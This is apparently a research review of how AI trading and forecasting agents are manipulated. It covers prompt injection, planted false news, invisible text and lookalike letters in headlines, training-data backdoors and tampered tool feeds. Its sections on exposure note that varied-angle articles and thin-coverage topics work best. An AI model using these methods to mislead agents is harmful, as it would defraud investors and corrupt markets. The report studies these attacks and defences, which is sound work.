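Developers mainly defend their models by training them on attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write malicious instructions, then trains the model to ignore them while still finishing its legitimate task. OpenAI reports that in its own test, the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Companies can also add safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, these safeguards cut the share of single attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%.

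A defense's good score against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which attackers adapted to each defense and got past several that had reportedly stopped every attack in earlier tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

An operator can also limit the damage a hijacked model can do. In a forecasting system, the model that reads the web could return only a probability, while ordinary code sets the order size and holds the account password. A hidden command could then not empty the account, but it could still produce a forecast of 95% for the plant, which is enough for a price manipulator.

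None of this training or filtering addresses a false-evidence attack. As Wang and Saxena point out, the usual defenses look for text that resembles an instruction, and a false report contains no such text.

### Commands compared with false reports

Wang and Saxena tested both kinds of text on the same stock-trading agent, using 15 US stocks. Instruction-style text changed the agent's decision in 13.8% of 3,000 runs, and false information changed it in 61.7% of 3,750 runs. A decision counted as changed if the action or the number of shares differed from what the agent chose without the planted text.

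The instructions came in four types. Text that claimed authority over the agent worked best, changing 22.8% of decisions, followed by direct attempts to rewrite the agent's instructions, at 16.9%. Text that tried to bypass its trading rules changed 8.9%, and text that tried to misuse its tools changed 6.7%. The results also varied by stock. Instructions changed none of the decisions on Apple, while false information changed 74%. On Amazon, instructions changed 52% of decisions and false information changed 87%.

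Wang and Saxena's explanation is that the agent has a specific goal, trading on the evidence, and resists text that tells it to abandon that goal. A false report, however, gives it evidence to trade on. They contrast their result with earlier work in which direct prompt injection succeeded at least 90% of the time on general-purpose models.

The two categories overlap slightly, because one of the five types of "false information" presents a few selected indicators and also tells the agent to decide on those alone, which is partly a command. Without that type, the average for false information would be about 64%, so the overlap doesn't explain the gap.

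The agent's lack of tools is a bigger limitation. Wang and Saxena kept the design to a single model call so that they could attribute any failure to the model's decision-making. But this meant that text designed to make the agent misuse tools could not work as intended, and the few changes it caused came from wording that happened to sound relevant to the market. Excluding that type raises the rate for instructions to 16.2%.

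Agents that can open web pages, place orders with a broker and save notes for later could fail in ways this experiment did not test. A hidden command might lead such an agent to more pages written by the attacker, or make it reveal its positions or place an order directly. The comparison also used fixed texts that nobody had refined against the agent, and its main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The experiment is good evidence that false news changes a simple agent's decision more effectively than hidden instructions do, but it doesn't establish that hidden instructions are a minor risk for an agent with access to a brokerage account.

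### Headlines that people and programs read differently

Text that people can't see can mislead a program without giving it a command. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) separately tested the two tricks mentioned earlier, lookalike letters and invisible clauses. Replacing letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet stopped the trading system from matching the headline to the stock, so it missed real news. The invisible clause added bad news about the company, which makes it a false-evidence attack hidden from human readers. The attacker has to write the headline or alter someone else's, for example as a dishonest editor or by breaking into a publisher's systems.

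Rizvani and colleagues simulated a system that traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. One model forecast each stock's price from its past prices. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, scored headlines as good or bad news, and the system combined the two signals. It gained 19.2% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news. The researchers then reran the simulation thousands of times, each time altering the headlines about one stock on one day.

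The lookalike letters prevented the system from identifying the company in 99% of headlines, and the final return fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points. The invisible clause reversed FinBERT's judgment of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by an average of 3.18 points. Wang and Saxena's figure of 17.7 points, mentioned earlier, is the worst single result and came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. The paper's abstract calls it a loss of annual returns, but the simulation measured it over 14 months.

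An attacker could not have picked out that day in advance. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the final return by 4.6 points. Each trade affects how much cash is available for the next, so a single missed purchase can raise or lower the final return by changing later trades. The averages of 3 to 4 points are therefore a better guide to the harm than the worst case, though they measure the loss to the system's owner, not the attacker's profit.

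Newer general-purpose models were less affected by these attacks than FinBERT. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the average change in return was 0.5 points for lookalike letters and 0.7 for invisible text, and the worst loss was 2.4. For GPT-5, the averages were about 2 points and the worst loss was 7.6. But o3 earned less than FinBERT when nobody attacked, 16.8% against 19.2%, so an owner who thinks an attack is unlikely has a financial reason to choose the more vulnerable model. Specialized models can also fail on text with nothing hidden in it. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that natural-sounding rewording fooled financial language models such as FinBERT 93.4% of the time.

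Operators can clean up text before a model reads it. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that converts the lookalike letters from their attack back to normal ones. It stopped that attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, though it covers only the substitutions it was written to handle. Such filters don't seem to be standard. The team checked four popular programs for collecting web text. Only one removed hidden text, and none corrected lookalike letters by default.

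Invisible text can delay the denial of a false claim, an advantage for a manipulator that the simulation didn't measure. Denials ended the White House hoax of 2013 within minutes, but people can't deny a claim they haven't seen. If the article about the plant made its false claim only in invisible text, the regulator might not learn of it until someone investigated the trades.

### Corrupted training data

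Training-data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, before anyone uses the model. Attackers often do this to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it reads a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could get material into a training set. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is made but before a developer downloads it. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of two popular image datasets by buying $60 worth of expired domains. They also found that datasets that copy Wikipedia on a predictable schedule can pick up a false edit even if editors soon remove it.

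Whether poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough depends on how the number of documents an attacker needs grows with the size of the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

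Anyone with a few websites can publish 250 documents, so the effort of writing them offers little protection. But the main experiments tested a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind current trading agents, and it isn't known whether the number of documents needed stays the same for larger models.

This method is hard to use for a bet on a single event. To affect the plant contract, an attacker would have to publish the documents before a developer collected its training data, usually months before the model's release. The contract might not exist yet at that point. The attacker would also have to guess which model the agents would use in June. The poisoned documents would have to get through the developer's filters and keep their effect during later stages of training.

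The backdoor would also have to push the price in the direction the bettor wants. An agent that produces gibberish will probably place no order at all, which might disrupt trading but wouldn't push the price that way. Teaching a model to favor approval whenever it reads the plant's name would come closer. But the agent would still search for fresh news before forecasting, and that news might outweigh a bias from training.

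A general-purpose trigger would avoid some of these problems. If a certain phrase made a model trust whatever came after it, the attacker could plant the backdoor once and then use the phrase in articles about any event. The 2025 experiments did not test this kind of backdoor. Such a backdoor would be more useful to a group that planned to trade for years than to someone making one bet, and a developer who discovered the phrase could block it.

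The delay is also shorter if a trading firm regularly retrains its own model on recent news. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Someone poisoning a regularly retrained model might have to wait only weeks, and could target scheduled events such as elections and interest-rate decisions. Publishing a false article in the week of the event is still simpler, and the attacker doesn't need to know when anyone trains a model.

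### Altered prices, tools and records

Besides news, an agent relies on data such as market prices, responses from software tools and records of its own trades. To alter this data, an attacker usually has to break into a system or control a service that the agent uses, whereas a false-evidence attack requires only a place to publish. The suspected tampering with the Paris weather station would be an exception if agents were reading the station's measurements, because it would have corrupted a data feed and a settlement source at once.

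Research on altered price feeds began before trading agents used language models. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who could change prices on their way to an automated trader. They calculated a pattern of changes too small for a person to notice and added it to real market data. The pattern misled three trading algorithms on later data that the attacker hadn't seen, and it could work without knowledge of the targeted model. Those algorithms took only numbers as input, so the result doesn't show how a language model would respond to the same changes.

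In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two trading agents built on language models. One agent chose its tools and actions as it went along, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks, including technology stocks, in a simulation covering October with no trading fees.

In one test, researchers put a false tool provider between the flexible agent and its sources of prices and social posts. Agents often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets them call services run by other companies. The false provider behaved normally until a set date, then reported that Microsoft had fallen to $200 and Apple to $100, each a drop of about 60%. The agent bought 14 shares. The next day, the reported prices returned to about $520 for Microsoft and $258 for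 Apple, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, it mistakenly recorded that it still held the nine Apple shares it had sold, and made no trades.

Yan and colleagues regard the last step as a failure of the agent's memory, although their log of that day's input also mentions that part of the holding remained. The simulated profits would not have been available in a real market either, because a false quote sent to one agent would not have let it buy Microsoft shares at $200. An order to buy at no more than $200 would have gone unfilled, and an order to buy at any price would have been filled at the true price. False prices can still cause an agent to make real trades, but only at real market prices.

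Other tests falsified the agents' information about their own accounts. When the researchers added forged trades to the stored records, the flexible agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the fixed-sequence agent went from a gain of 0.99% to a loss of 0.17%. They also left the true records intact and falsified only the holdings shown to an agent. The fixed-sequence agent kept selling because the false data showed at every step that it still owned shares. Because the simulation allowed short selling, it built up a growing bet against a rising market and lost about 61% of its money.

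The flexible agent received the opposite error. It appeared to hold none of one stock, so it bought more each time. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock went up, even though the agent wasn't working properly. At one point it had 63% of its portfolio in a single stock, compared with a maximum of 39% without the attack.

The false-news test in *TradeTrap* has the same problem, because returns over a single month depend too much on luck to measure how badly an attack corrupted an agent's decisions. The flexible agent earned 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the researchers added fabricated stories. But the fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83% with fabricated stories, well above the roughly 1% it earned without an attack in the other tests.

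*TradeTrap* also tests what it calls prompt injection by reversing some of the directions in the agents' own operating instructions. The flexible agent's return fell to 0.89% and its trades rose from 47 to 391. This differs from a hidden-instruction attack because the person making the change needs access to the operator's system, and someone with that access could probably take the money more directly.

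Ordinary code would catch most of the false holdings if it compared the agent's records with the broker's before each order and stopped trading when they differed. It can also compare a reported price with a quote from the exchange where the order will go, which would have immediately shown that the reported 60% fall in Microsoft was false. These comparisons are much easier than checking a news story because there is an authoritative record that a program can read in a fraction of a second, but they fail if the attacker controls that record too.

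Altering one agent's files affects one account, which is rarely enough to move a price, so a tool provider that serves thousands of agents is a more attractive target. Wang and Saxena note that the agents trading for Robinhood's customers connect through the Model Context Protocol. These agents can also take data from other companies' tools. If one of those tools returned a false approval date for the plant, every agent that relied on it could make the same error at once, and there would be no false article for the public to find.

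## Whether the agent finds the planted article

A false article about the plant can change an agent's forecast only if it reaches the text that the model reads. Exposure is the share of runs in which a planted item reaches that text. Persuasion is whether the model changes its forecast after reading the item. The two are separate because a search tool picks the passages before the model weighs them, so an article that every search returns may still leave the forecast unchanged.

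In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval of false news separately from its effect on decisions. They added false news to the archive of an agent that traded Bitcoin daily over 60 days in 2023. A general method for writing fake news supplied 73% of the items the agent retrieved but changed only 15% of its decisions, or about 9 of 60. The team's method, tailored to financial news, supplied 69% of the items and changed 27% of the decisions, or about 16. It also tampered with the agent's instructions, which an outside publisher couldn't do, but it still changed 23% of decisions without that step. The retrieval figures are shares of items, not of runs, so they aren't comparable with the exposure rates below.

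### Who can publish where agents search

Zhang and Stadie point out that the commercial search services forecasting systems use index press-release wires, syndicated feeds and little-known outlets as well as newspapers. A press-release wire distributes announcements for a fee, and the false Litecoin announcement of 2021 went out on one. A syndicated feed automatically copies items from one site to others, so a false story can appear on several sites without any editor choosing to repeat it. The same indexes also include content farms, which are sites that produce cheap articles in bulk. Lu and Zhang note that many content farms already publish text written by language models, and that open news crawlers collect from tens of thousands of sites without vetting them.

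An outsider can also add text to a page that agents already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions to three openly available research agents, in 11 groups on topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency. Of the addresses the agents retrieved, 17% to 23% were pages on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a group that compared products.

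The researchers then simulated adding a short promotional text to the page that came up most often on each topic. The altered page reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. Getting the page retrieved was the main obstacle, because one of the three agents cited it whenever its search returned it. The test favored the attacker, since the researchers chose each page after seeing what the agents' own searches returned. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, the exposure rate was 21.5%.

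Cryptocurrency, the topic closest to trading, was harder to attack. Few pages recurred, and the agents mentioned the invented investment at most 30% of the time even after reading the planted text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown roadside-assistance company. They did not test how long such a text would survive moderation, but one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of hoax articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade.

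Commercial research agents differ widely in how often they cite such pages. Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from them, while OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages across 176 reports. Both may have read more of these pages than they cited.

### False news from the prediction platforms

Prediction platforms also publish news, and some of it is false. On 3 August 2026, Polymarket's main account on X posted that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require shoppers to show ID at city-owned grocery stores. Mamdani said in an interview that day that shoppers would not need ID. According to Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you*, the post drew 19.6 million views, and Polymarket used it to promote a market on whether Mamdani would open such a store by the end of the year. An agent researching that contract on X could have found the false claim on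 Polymarket's own account.

Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* lists earlier cases. Polymarket attributed an invented quotation to Jeff Bezos. It also claimed that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran during a communications blackout that made independent reporting almost impossible. Kalshi posted that the United States and Denmark were in talks over buying Greenland, and deleted the post after Denmark said the talks concerned Arctic security. A Kalshi spokeswoman told Axios that, in rare cases, the company relies on inaccurate sources when it moves fast.

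Accounts affiliated with Polymarket spread such claims further. CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) identified at least eleven accounts that present themselves as news sources and have a link to Polymarket. Together they drew more than three times as many impressions as Polymarket's official account. The false claims were not necessarily tied to any bet, so they are evidence of carelessness more than of manipulation, but a careless post can still corrupt a forecast. xAI's forecasting system can search X, but Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt version could not, so their results don't show how often such posts reach xAI's system.

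Polymarket also displays AI-written news timelines on some of its market pages. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded every timeline on markets with at least $1 million at stake, covering 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. According to CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), the Associated Press confirmed that 353 links bearing its name did not lead to authentic stories. One entry contained a false report that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president. A language model may have invented errors like this one without drawing on any false article.

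An entry from 23 May credited the *Financial Times* with reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal, when the newspaper had written only that they were "edging closer" to one. The entry linked to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian network, which had misreported the newspaper's story as saying the deal was complete. CJR found more than a thousand citations of that network across Polymarket, dozens of them disguised as links to outlets such as Reuters.

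The search results behind the timelines came from Linkup, a company that sells web search to developers of AI applications. Trading agents may use the same kind of service. The Iran entry is therefore good evidence that a distorted story can pass through a commercial search tool and appear beside a live market price under a trusted newspaper's name. An agent that opened the page to check the contract's rules might also read the timeline. Polymarket labels the timelines experimental and says they don't affect how a market settles.

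### Sites built for chatbots to find

The network behind the Iran story is called Pravda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes it as a collection of pro-Kremlin sites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items, almost certainly to shape the answers of language models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites and judged that they were meant to influence what chatbots retrieve, not to reach human readers, as Meduza (2025) reported. The sites copy from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources instead of producing their own reports.

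NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims. According to Riddle, 56 of 450 answers, or about 12%, linked directly to Pravda sites. A larger share repeated the claims, but the links are better evidence of exposure because a model can also pick up a claim from its training data or from another site.

Later studies disagree about how well the strategy works. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when asked general questions about Ukraine. They criticize the earlier studies for testing too few questions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organization, while 52% directly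 refuted them.

The highest rate comes from questions about topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers (128 per model). When established outlets have published nothing on a topic, a search returns what other sites have published. The three studies used different questions and definitions of a bad answer, so the lack of mainstream coverage may explain only part of the difference in their rates.

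Coverage also varies between prediction-market contracts. A presidential election generates thousands of genuine articles a day, but the approval of a single industrial plant might get a handful in a month, so a false article about the plant would have few competitors. But when Zhang and Stadie ran tests on contracts about whether a price would be above a given level on a certain date, a system that searched once found the planted article in only 5% of runs, because many genuine price reports ranked above it.

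### One search compared with many

Zhang and Stadie measured exposure most directly. For each period they studied, they collected two weeks of real news and split it into 220-word passages. They then added one invented article that favored a chosen direction, and let each forecasting system search the archive as it normally would. They counted a run as exposed only if the article was in the text the model used to make its forecast, after any filtering by the system.

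The first experiment tested five simple systems on 183 questions about stocks. Each system made a single forecast from a few passages, usually five. Four of them found the planted article in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which added the keyword search and reordering that many commercial systems use, found it in 15%. In a search by meaning alone, the false article is one of many passages about the company. Keyword search and reordering favor an article about exactly the right company and event, which is what a manipulator would write. The rate also depended on what else was in the news, ranging from 7% to 29% across the four periods, but the choice of language model made no detectable difference.

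The rebuilt versions of the AIA Forecaster and the xAI system did far worse than the best of the simple systems, which found the planted article in 17% of runs on 60 of the same questions. On those questions, at least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents found it in 88% of runs, and at least one of the xAI system's eight forecasts drew on a search that found it in 90%.

Most of this difference follows from the number of searches. If ten agents each had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, at least one would find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Real searches on one question aren't independent, but each agent in these systems could also search up to six times. Thorough research involves many different searches, and a false article needs to match only one of them.

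The 90% figure includes runs in which only one agent in ten saw the article, and an agent typically read about 22 passages, so the figure does not show that the article dominated what these systems read. But the AIA Forecaster's supervisor also read the article in 78% of runs. A supervisor investigating a surprising forecast may well search for the event that the article invented.

### More copies or more angles

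Publishing the same story repeatedly helped little. Zhang and Stadie put up to eight versions of an article in the archive (the original plus paraphrases), and exposure rose from 21% to 28%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The versions matched the same searches, so they mostly displaced one another in the results instead of appearing in searches that the original had missed.

Coverage from different angles had a much larger effect. In a separate test on 44 questions, exposure stayed at 25% with four articles written from the same angle, but rose to 59% with four that reported the same invented event from different angles. A question about a share price can lead an agent to search for the company's earnings, its competitors, recent trading or the wider economy, and varied coverage can turn up in each of these searches. The varied articles shared no more words with the question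 than the original did, so simple keyword matching doesn't explain the rise.

Exposure is therefore hard to judge by counting articles. Eight near-identical reports may reach an agent hardly more often than one, but a few reports that look unrelated can reach it much more often. With varied coverage, the share of opposing forecasts that reversed also rose from 26% to 42%, but 44 questions are too few to establish that the increase is real.

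### The larger archive

Lu and Zhang's program retrieved the planted article in 84% of the question-and-article pairs they tested. The article's best position in the search results averaged 3.4. This exposure was much higher than Zhang and Stadie found for simple systems, even though Lu and Zhang's archive of 17.4 million articles was thousands of times larger.

One likely reason is how much each system collects. Zhang and Stadie's simple systems usually kept five passages. Lu and Zhang's program searched with both the question and the model's five queries and took the 20 closest matches, which left more room for a false article. Lu and Zhang's false articles were also written for the specific question, and few genuine articles address a question so directly. A larger archive protects an agent only if it contains more genuine articles that closely match the search.

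The next step, in which a model rates each result for relevance, gave no protection either. The model rated planted articles 5.8 out of 6 on average and genuine ones 3.4. When Lu and Zhang planted five articles per question and made the relevance test stricter, false material made up a larger share of the articles kept. The looser test kept up to ten articles, of which an average of 4.1 were planted, while the stricter test kept up to five, of which an average of 3.7 were planted. The program was more accurate with the stricter test when nobody attacked it, so its owner would have good reason to prefer that setting.

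### From exposure to a changed forecast

A high exposure rate matters only if forecasts change as a result. Zhang and Stadie measured the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts initially opposed to the attacker's direction that moved to the attacker's side. Some forecasts change sides by chance when the same system runs again, so the researchers also measured a floor, the reversal rate in runs where the article never reached the model.

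For the simple system with 15% exposure, 76% of opposing forecasts on stocks reversed when it found the article and 20% reversed when it didn't. The overall rate is therefore

(0.15 × 76%) + (0.85 × 20%) = 11.4% + 17% ≈ 28%.

Even without the article, 20% of the forecasts would have reversed by chance, so the article accounts for about 8 of those 28 percentage points. The chance rate is this high because many of the original forecasts predicted a price change close to zero, and a small random variation was enough to turn a slight rise into a slight fall.

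Prediction-market questions had a much lower baseline reversal rate, about 5% for the same simple system, so a reversal there is more likely to come from the article. Zhang and Stadie tested 308 such questions from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. The table shows the share of runs in which each system found the article, then the share of opposing forecasts that reversed, whether or not the system found it.

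| System | Stocks: found / reversed | Politics: found / reversed | Economics: found / reversed | Sports: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | 17% / 33% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% | 23% / 16% |
| AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | 88% / 33% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% | 88% / 22% |
| xAI system (rebuilt) | 90% / 41% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% | 85% / 26% |

The two 33% reversal rates for stocks have different causes. The simple system rarely found the article, so most of its reversals were due to chance. The AIA Forecaster nearly always found it, and Zhang and Stadie attribute most of its reversals to the article. The equal rates therefore don't mean that the two systems were equally exposed to planted news.

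Politics was the most vulnerable subject. The two many-agent systems found nearly every planted political article and reversed between 63% and 74% of their opposing forecasts, about twice the simple system's rate or more. They found sports articles almost as often but reversed far fewer forecasts, so the difference must arise after the model reads the article. The systems with the best forecasting records would be easier targets for someone trying to manipulate political contracts.

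### How far the results apply to the live web

The exposure rates of about 90% come from searches of frozen archives of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 passages. Zhang and Stadie used these archives instead of the vendors' live web search because a live test would have meant publishing false financial news where real investors could read it. In the archive, the false article was available immediately and competed with only two weeks of news. On the web, a search engine might take days to index a new site, rank it far below established outlets or never include it.

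Lu and Zhang show that a false article can rank highly among millions of others, but they too inserted their articles directly into the archive. They acknowledge that a real attacker would have to wait for the page to be indexed, that crawlers might never collect it, and that the attacker might have to publish more articles to compensate. If the contract is short-lived, the attacker has little time to wait or publish more.

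Zhang and colleagues came closer to real conditions because their agents used live Google results, and the researchers altered only the returned text. An attacker who adds to an established page doesn't have to wait for a search engine to find a new site, although the engine still has to index the change. But their questions were mostly about consumer choices, where old discussion threads stay useful for years. A question about whether a regulator will act by 30 June depends on recent news, so an old thread is less likely to come up.

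The rates of about 90% are therefore most useful for comparing designs. They are strong evidence that, once a planted article is in the index, many varied searches find it far more often than a single search does. They don't show that a new article on an unknown site would reach nine out of ten real trading systems. The false article about the plant would compete with little genuine coverage, but a search engine would still have to index it before the contract settled.

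## How far a false article moves a forecast

Once a false article reaches the model, it usually determines the forecast. Zhang and Stadie measured this effect separately from the search by placing the false article first among the five passages the model read, and compared the result with the clean forecast, which the same system gave on the same question without the false article. The other four passages were genuine and closely matched the question.

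### One article among five

The tests used the same 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions as the search experiments. For each question, language models that were not being tested wrote one article reporting an invented event that favored a chosen side. For prediction-market questions, the chosen side was usually the one traders considered less likely. The stock articles contained no price figures or predictions, so the forecasting model had to infer the stock's direction. The prediction-market articles could include numbers and invented quotations, but not the outcome.

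On stocks, the false article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts by five simple systems running on three models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash). The rate was 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for Grok 4.20. On the prediction-market questions, it reversed 74% of opposing forecasts by one simple system running on four of these five models, and the rate varied little between models.

In one example, the rebuilt xAI system forecast that Disney's share price would rise 1.4% over the five trading days after 26 June 2026, with seven of its eight internal forecasts positive. The researchers then added a false report of a $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission to the archive, and the system found it through its own search. The average forecast changed to a loss of 2.4%, with seven of the eight forecasts negative. In one of the negative forecasts, the fine was listed with several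 other problems as outweighing the success of *Toy Story 5*.

Chance explains only a small part of these reversals. When Zhang and Stadie reran clean stock forecasts, 17% of those that had opposed the attacker's direction switched to it. The rate for market questions was about 5%.

The researchers also checked whether any new article would have the same effect. On a separate set of questions, they put a genuine article from the same fortnight in the first position. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions (whether to forecast a rise, a fall or a move too small to act on), while a false article changed 64%. The genuine article moved the typical stock forecast by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the false one. On market questions, the genuine article moved 17% of forecasts across the 50% line and the false one moved 52%.

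Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim causes most of the effect and simply adding a new document causes about a third. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean that false news affects models' forecasts more than true news does. The genuine articles were recent stories that the system had not retrieved, while the false ones addressed the exact question. A true report of an equally decisive event might have moved the forecasts just as far.

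The 82% is also based only on stock articles that had already moved another model's forecast in the intended direction, because the researchers rejected any that didn't. They ran the same check on the market articles but kept those that failed it, so the 74% for market articles is probably the better guide to an ordinary attempt.

### Differences between subjects and systems

The table gives the reversal rate when the researchers made sure that each system read the article.

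| System | Stocks | Politics | Economics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | 80% | 88% | 83% | 51% |
| AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | 54% | 63% | 62% | 31% |
| xAI system (rebuilt) | 93% | 77% | 69% | 33% |

Sports forecasts were the most resistant to false articles in all three systems. Zhang and Stadie don't explain why, but one likely reason is that a single report, such as news of a player's injury, rarely settles the result of a match. Political and economic contracts often depend on one announcement, as the plant contract does. If a party leader has agreed to support a bill, for example, the vote may be nearly certain.

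The AIA Forecaster's rates are lower mainly because each agent reads more. The false article was one of about 22 passages an agent read, compared with one of five for a simple system. On stocks, it changed 60% of the simple system's decisions, 39% of a single AIA agent's decisions and 34% of the final decisions after averaging. Averaging ten forecasts therefore added little protection once all the agents had read the article.

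The choice of model mattered more. The AIA Forecaster in the table ran on the three cheaper models, while the xAI system ran on Grok 4.20. When Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA Forecaster on Grok 4.20, its reversal rate on stocks rose to 96%. This result removes the AIA Forecaster's apparent advantage over the xAI system, which readers might otherwise have distrusted because Stadie worked on the original AIA report.

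The false article had less effect on longer-range forecasts. Zhang and Stadie showed the systems the same article and asked about the share prices of 37 companies from ForecastBench in 7 days and in 30. The simple systems' reversal rate fell from 72% to 54%, the AIA Forecaster's from 53% to 38%, and the xAI system's from 95% to 39%. The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 17% to 61%. The article was equally fresh in both cases, so its age doesn't explain the drop. Over a month, other events have more time to outweigh one piece of news.

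Lu and Zhang found a similar difference between forecasting platforms. Five false articles per question reversed 74% of opposing forecasts on Polymarket questions and 58% on Metaculus questions, which tend to run longer and have more detailed rules. Only 57 of their questions came from Metaculus, so the difference is suggestive at best. If it holds, contracts that settle within days are the easiest to influence.

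### From one article to ten

Lu and Zhang measured how the effect grows with the number of articles. They used 500 settled ForecastBench questions, planted up to ten articles per question in their large news archive, and let the program search as usual. They included only forecasts that, without the planted articles, were on the opposite side of 50% from the one the attacker wanted, so their measure is the same as the reversal rate.

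When the articles favored "yes", one article flipped 56% of eligible forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Across all forecasts, one article raised the average probability by 13 percentage points, about half the 27-point rise from ten articles.

Lu and Zhang used two controls to measure how much of this effect the false content caused. They first ran the clean program twice, and forecasts flipped in 12% of cases, which is the baseline. They then planted five neutral articles per question, which gave equal weight to both outcomes, and 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it. With five false articles the figure was 74%, so the slant of the articles explains the 44-percentage-point difference.

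There was no control with a single neutral article, so the effect of one article's slant can only be estimated. It is probably between 26 points (the 56% minus the effect of five neutral articles) and 44 points (the 56% minus the floor).

The neutral articles had such a large effect because the models tended to give higher probabilities whenever they had more to read. Lu and Zhang's models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they forecast poorly. Only 15% of the events happened. Answering 15% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.127 (lower is better), although nobody could have known that rate in advance. The main program scored 0.250, the same as always answering 50%. The best version with search scored 0.184, and market prices scored 0.074.

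We can therefore infer little about the strongest current systems from the exact figures for one to ten articles. The newer models Zhang and Stadie tested showed no such increase. On 83 stock questions where the clean forecast clearly opposed the article, one article at the top of the list reversed 76% of forecasts, as did three.

The results may differ because, in Lu and Zhang's test, the extra articles improved the chance that a false article ranked near the top and made up much of what the model read. With five articles planted, the average forecast rose by 26 points when one of them ranked first, but by only 8 when none ranked above seventh. In Zhang and Stadie's test, the first article already had the best position, so the others could add little.

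### Why the models go along

One possible explanation is that the models can't recognize false news. Zhang and Stadie tested this by showing four models each passage with only the date and asking whether the passage was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68% of the genuine articles. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged only 20% of them but missed 8% of the false ones.

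If one article in five were false, the models would wrongly flag nearly two true articles for each false one they caught. The share of planted articles in real news is presumably far lower, so almost every article they flagged would be true. The models make these errors because their training ended before the events being reported, so a true report is as new to them as an invented one.

The models could still detect some difference between fabricated and genuine passages. When the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. They can identify the most suspicious passage, perhaps from its style, but they can't judge how suspicious a passage has to look before it is probably false. A forecasting system in actual use is never told that exactly one passage is false.

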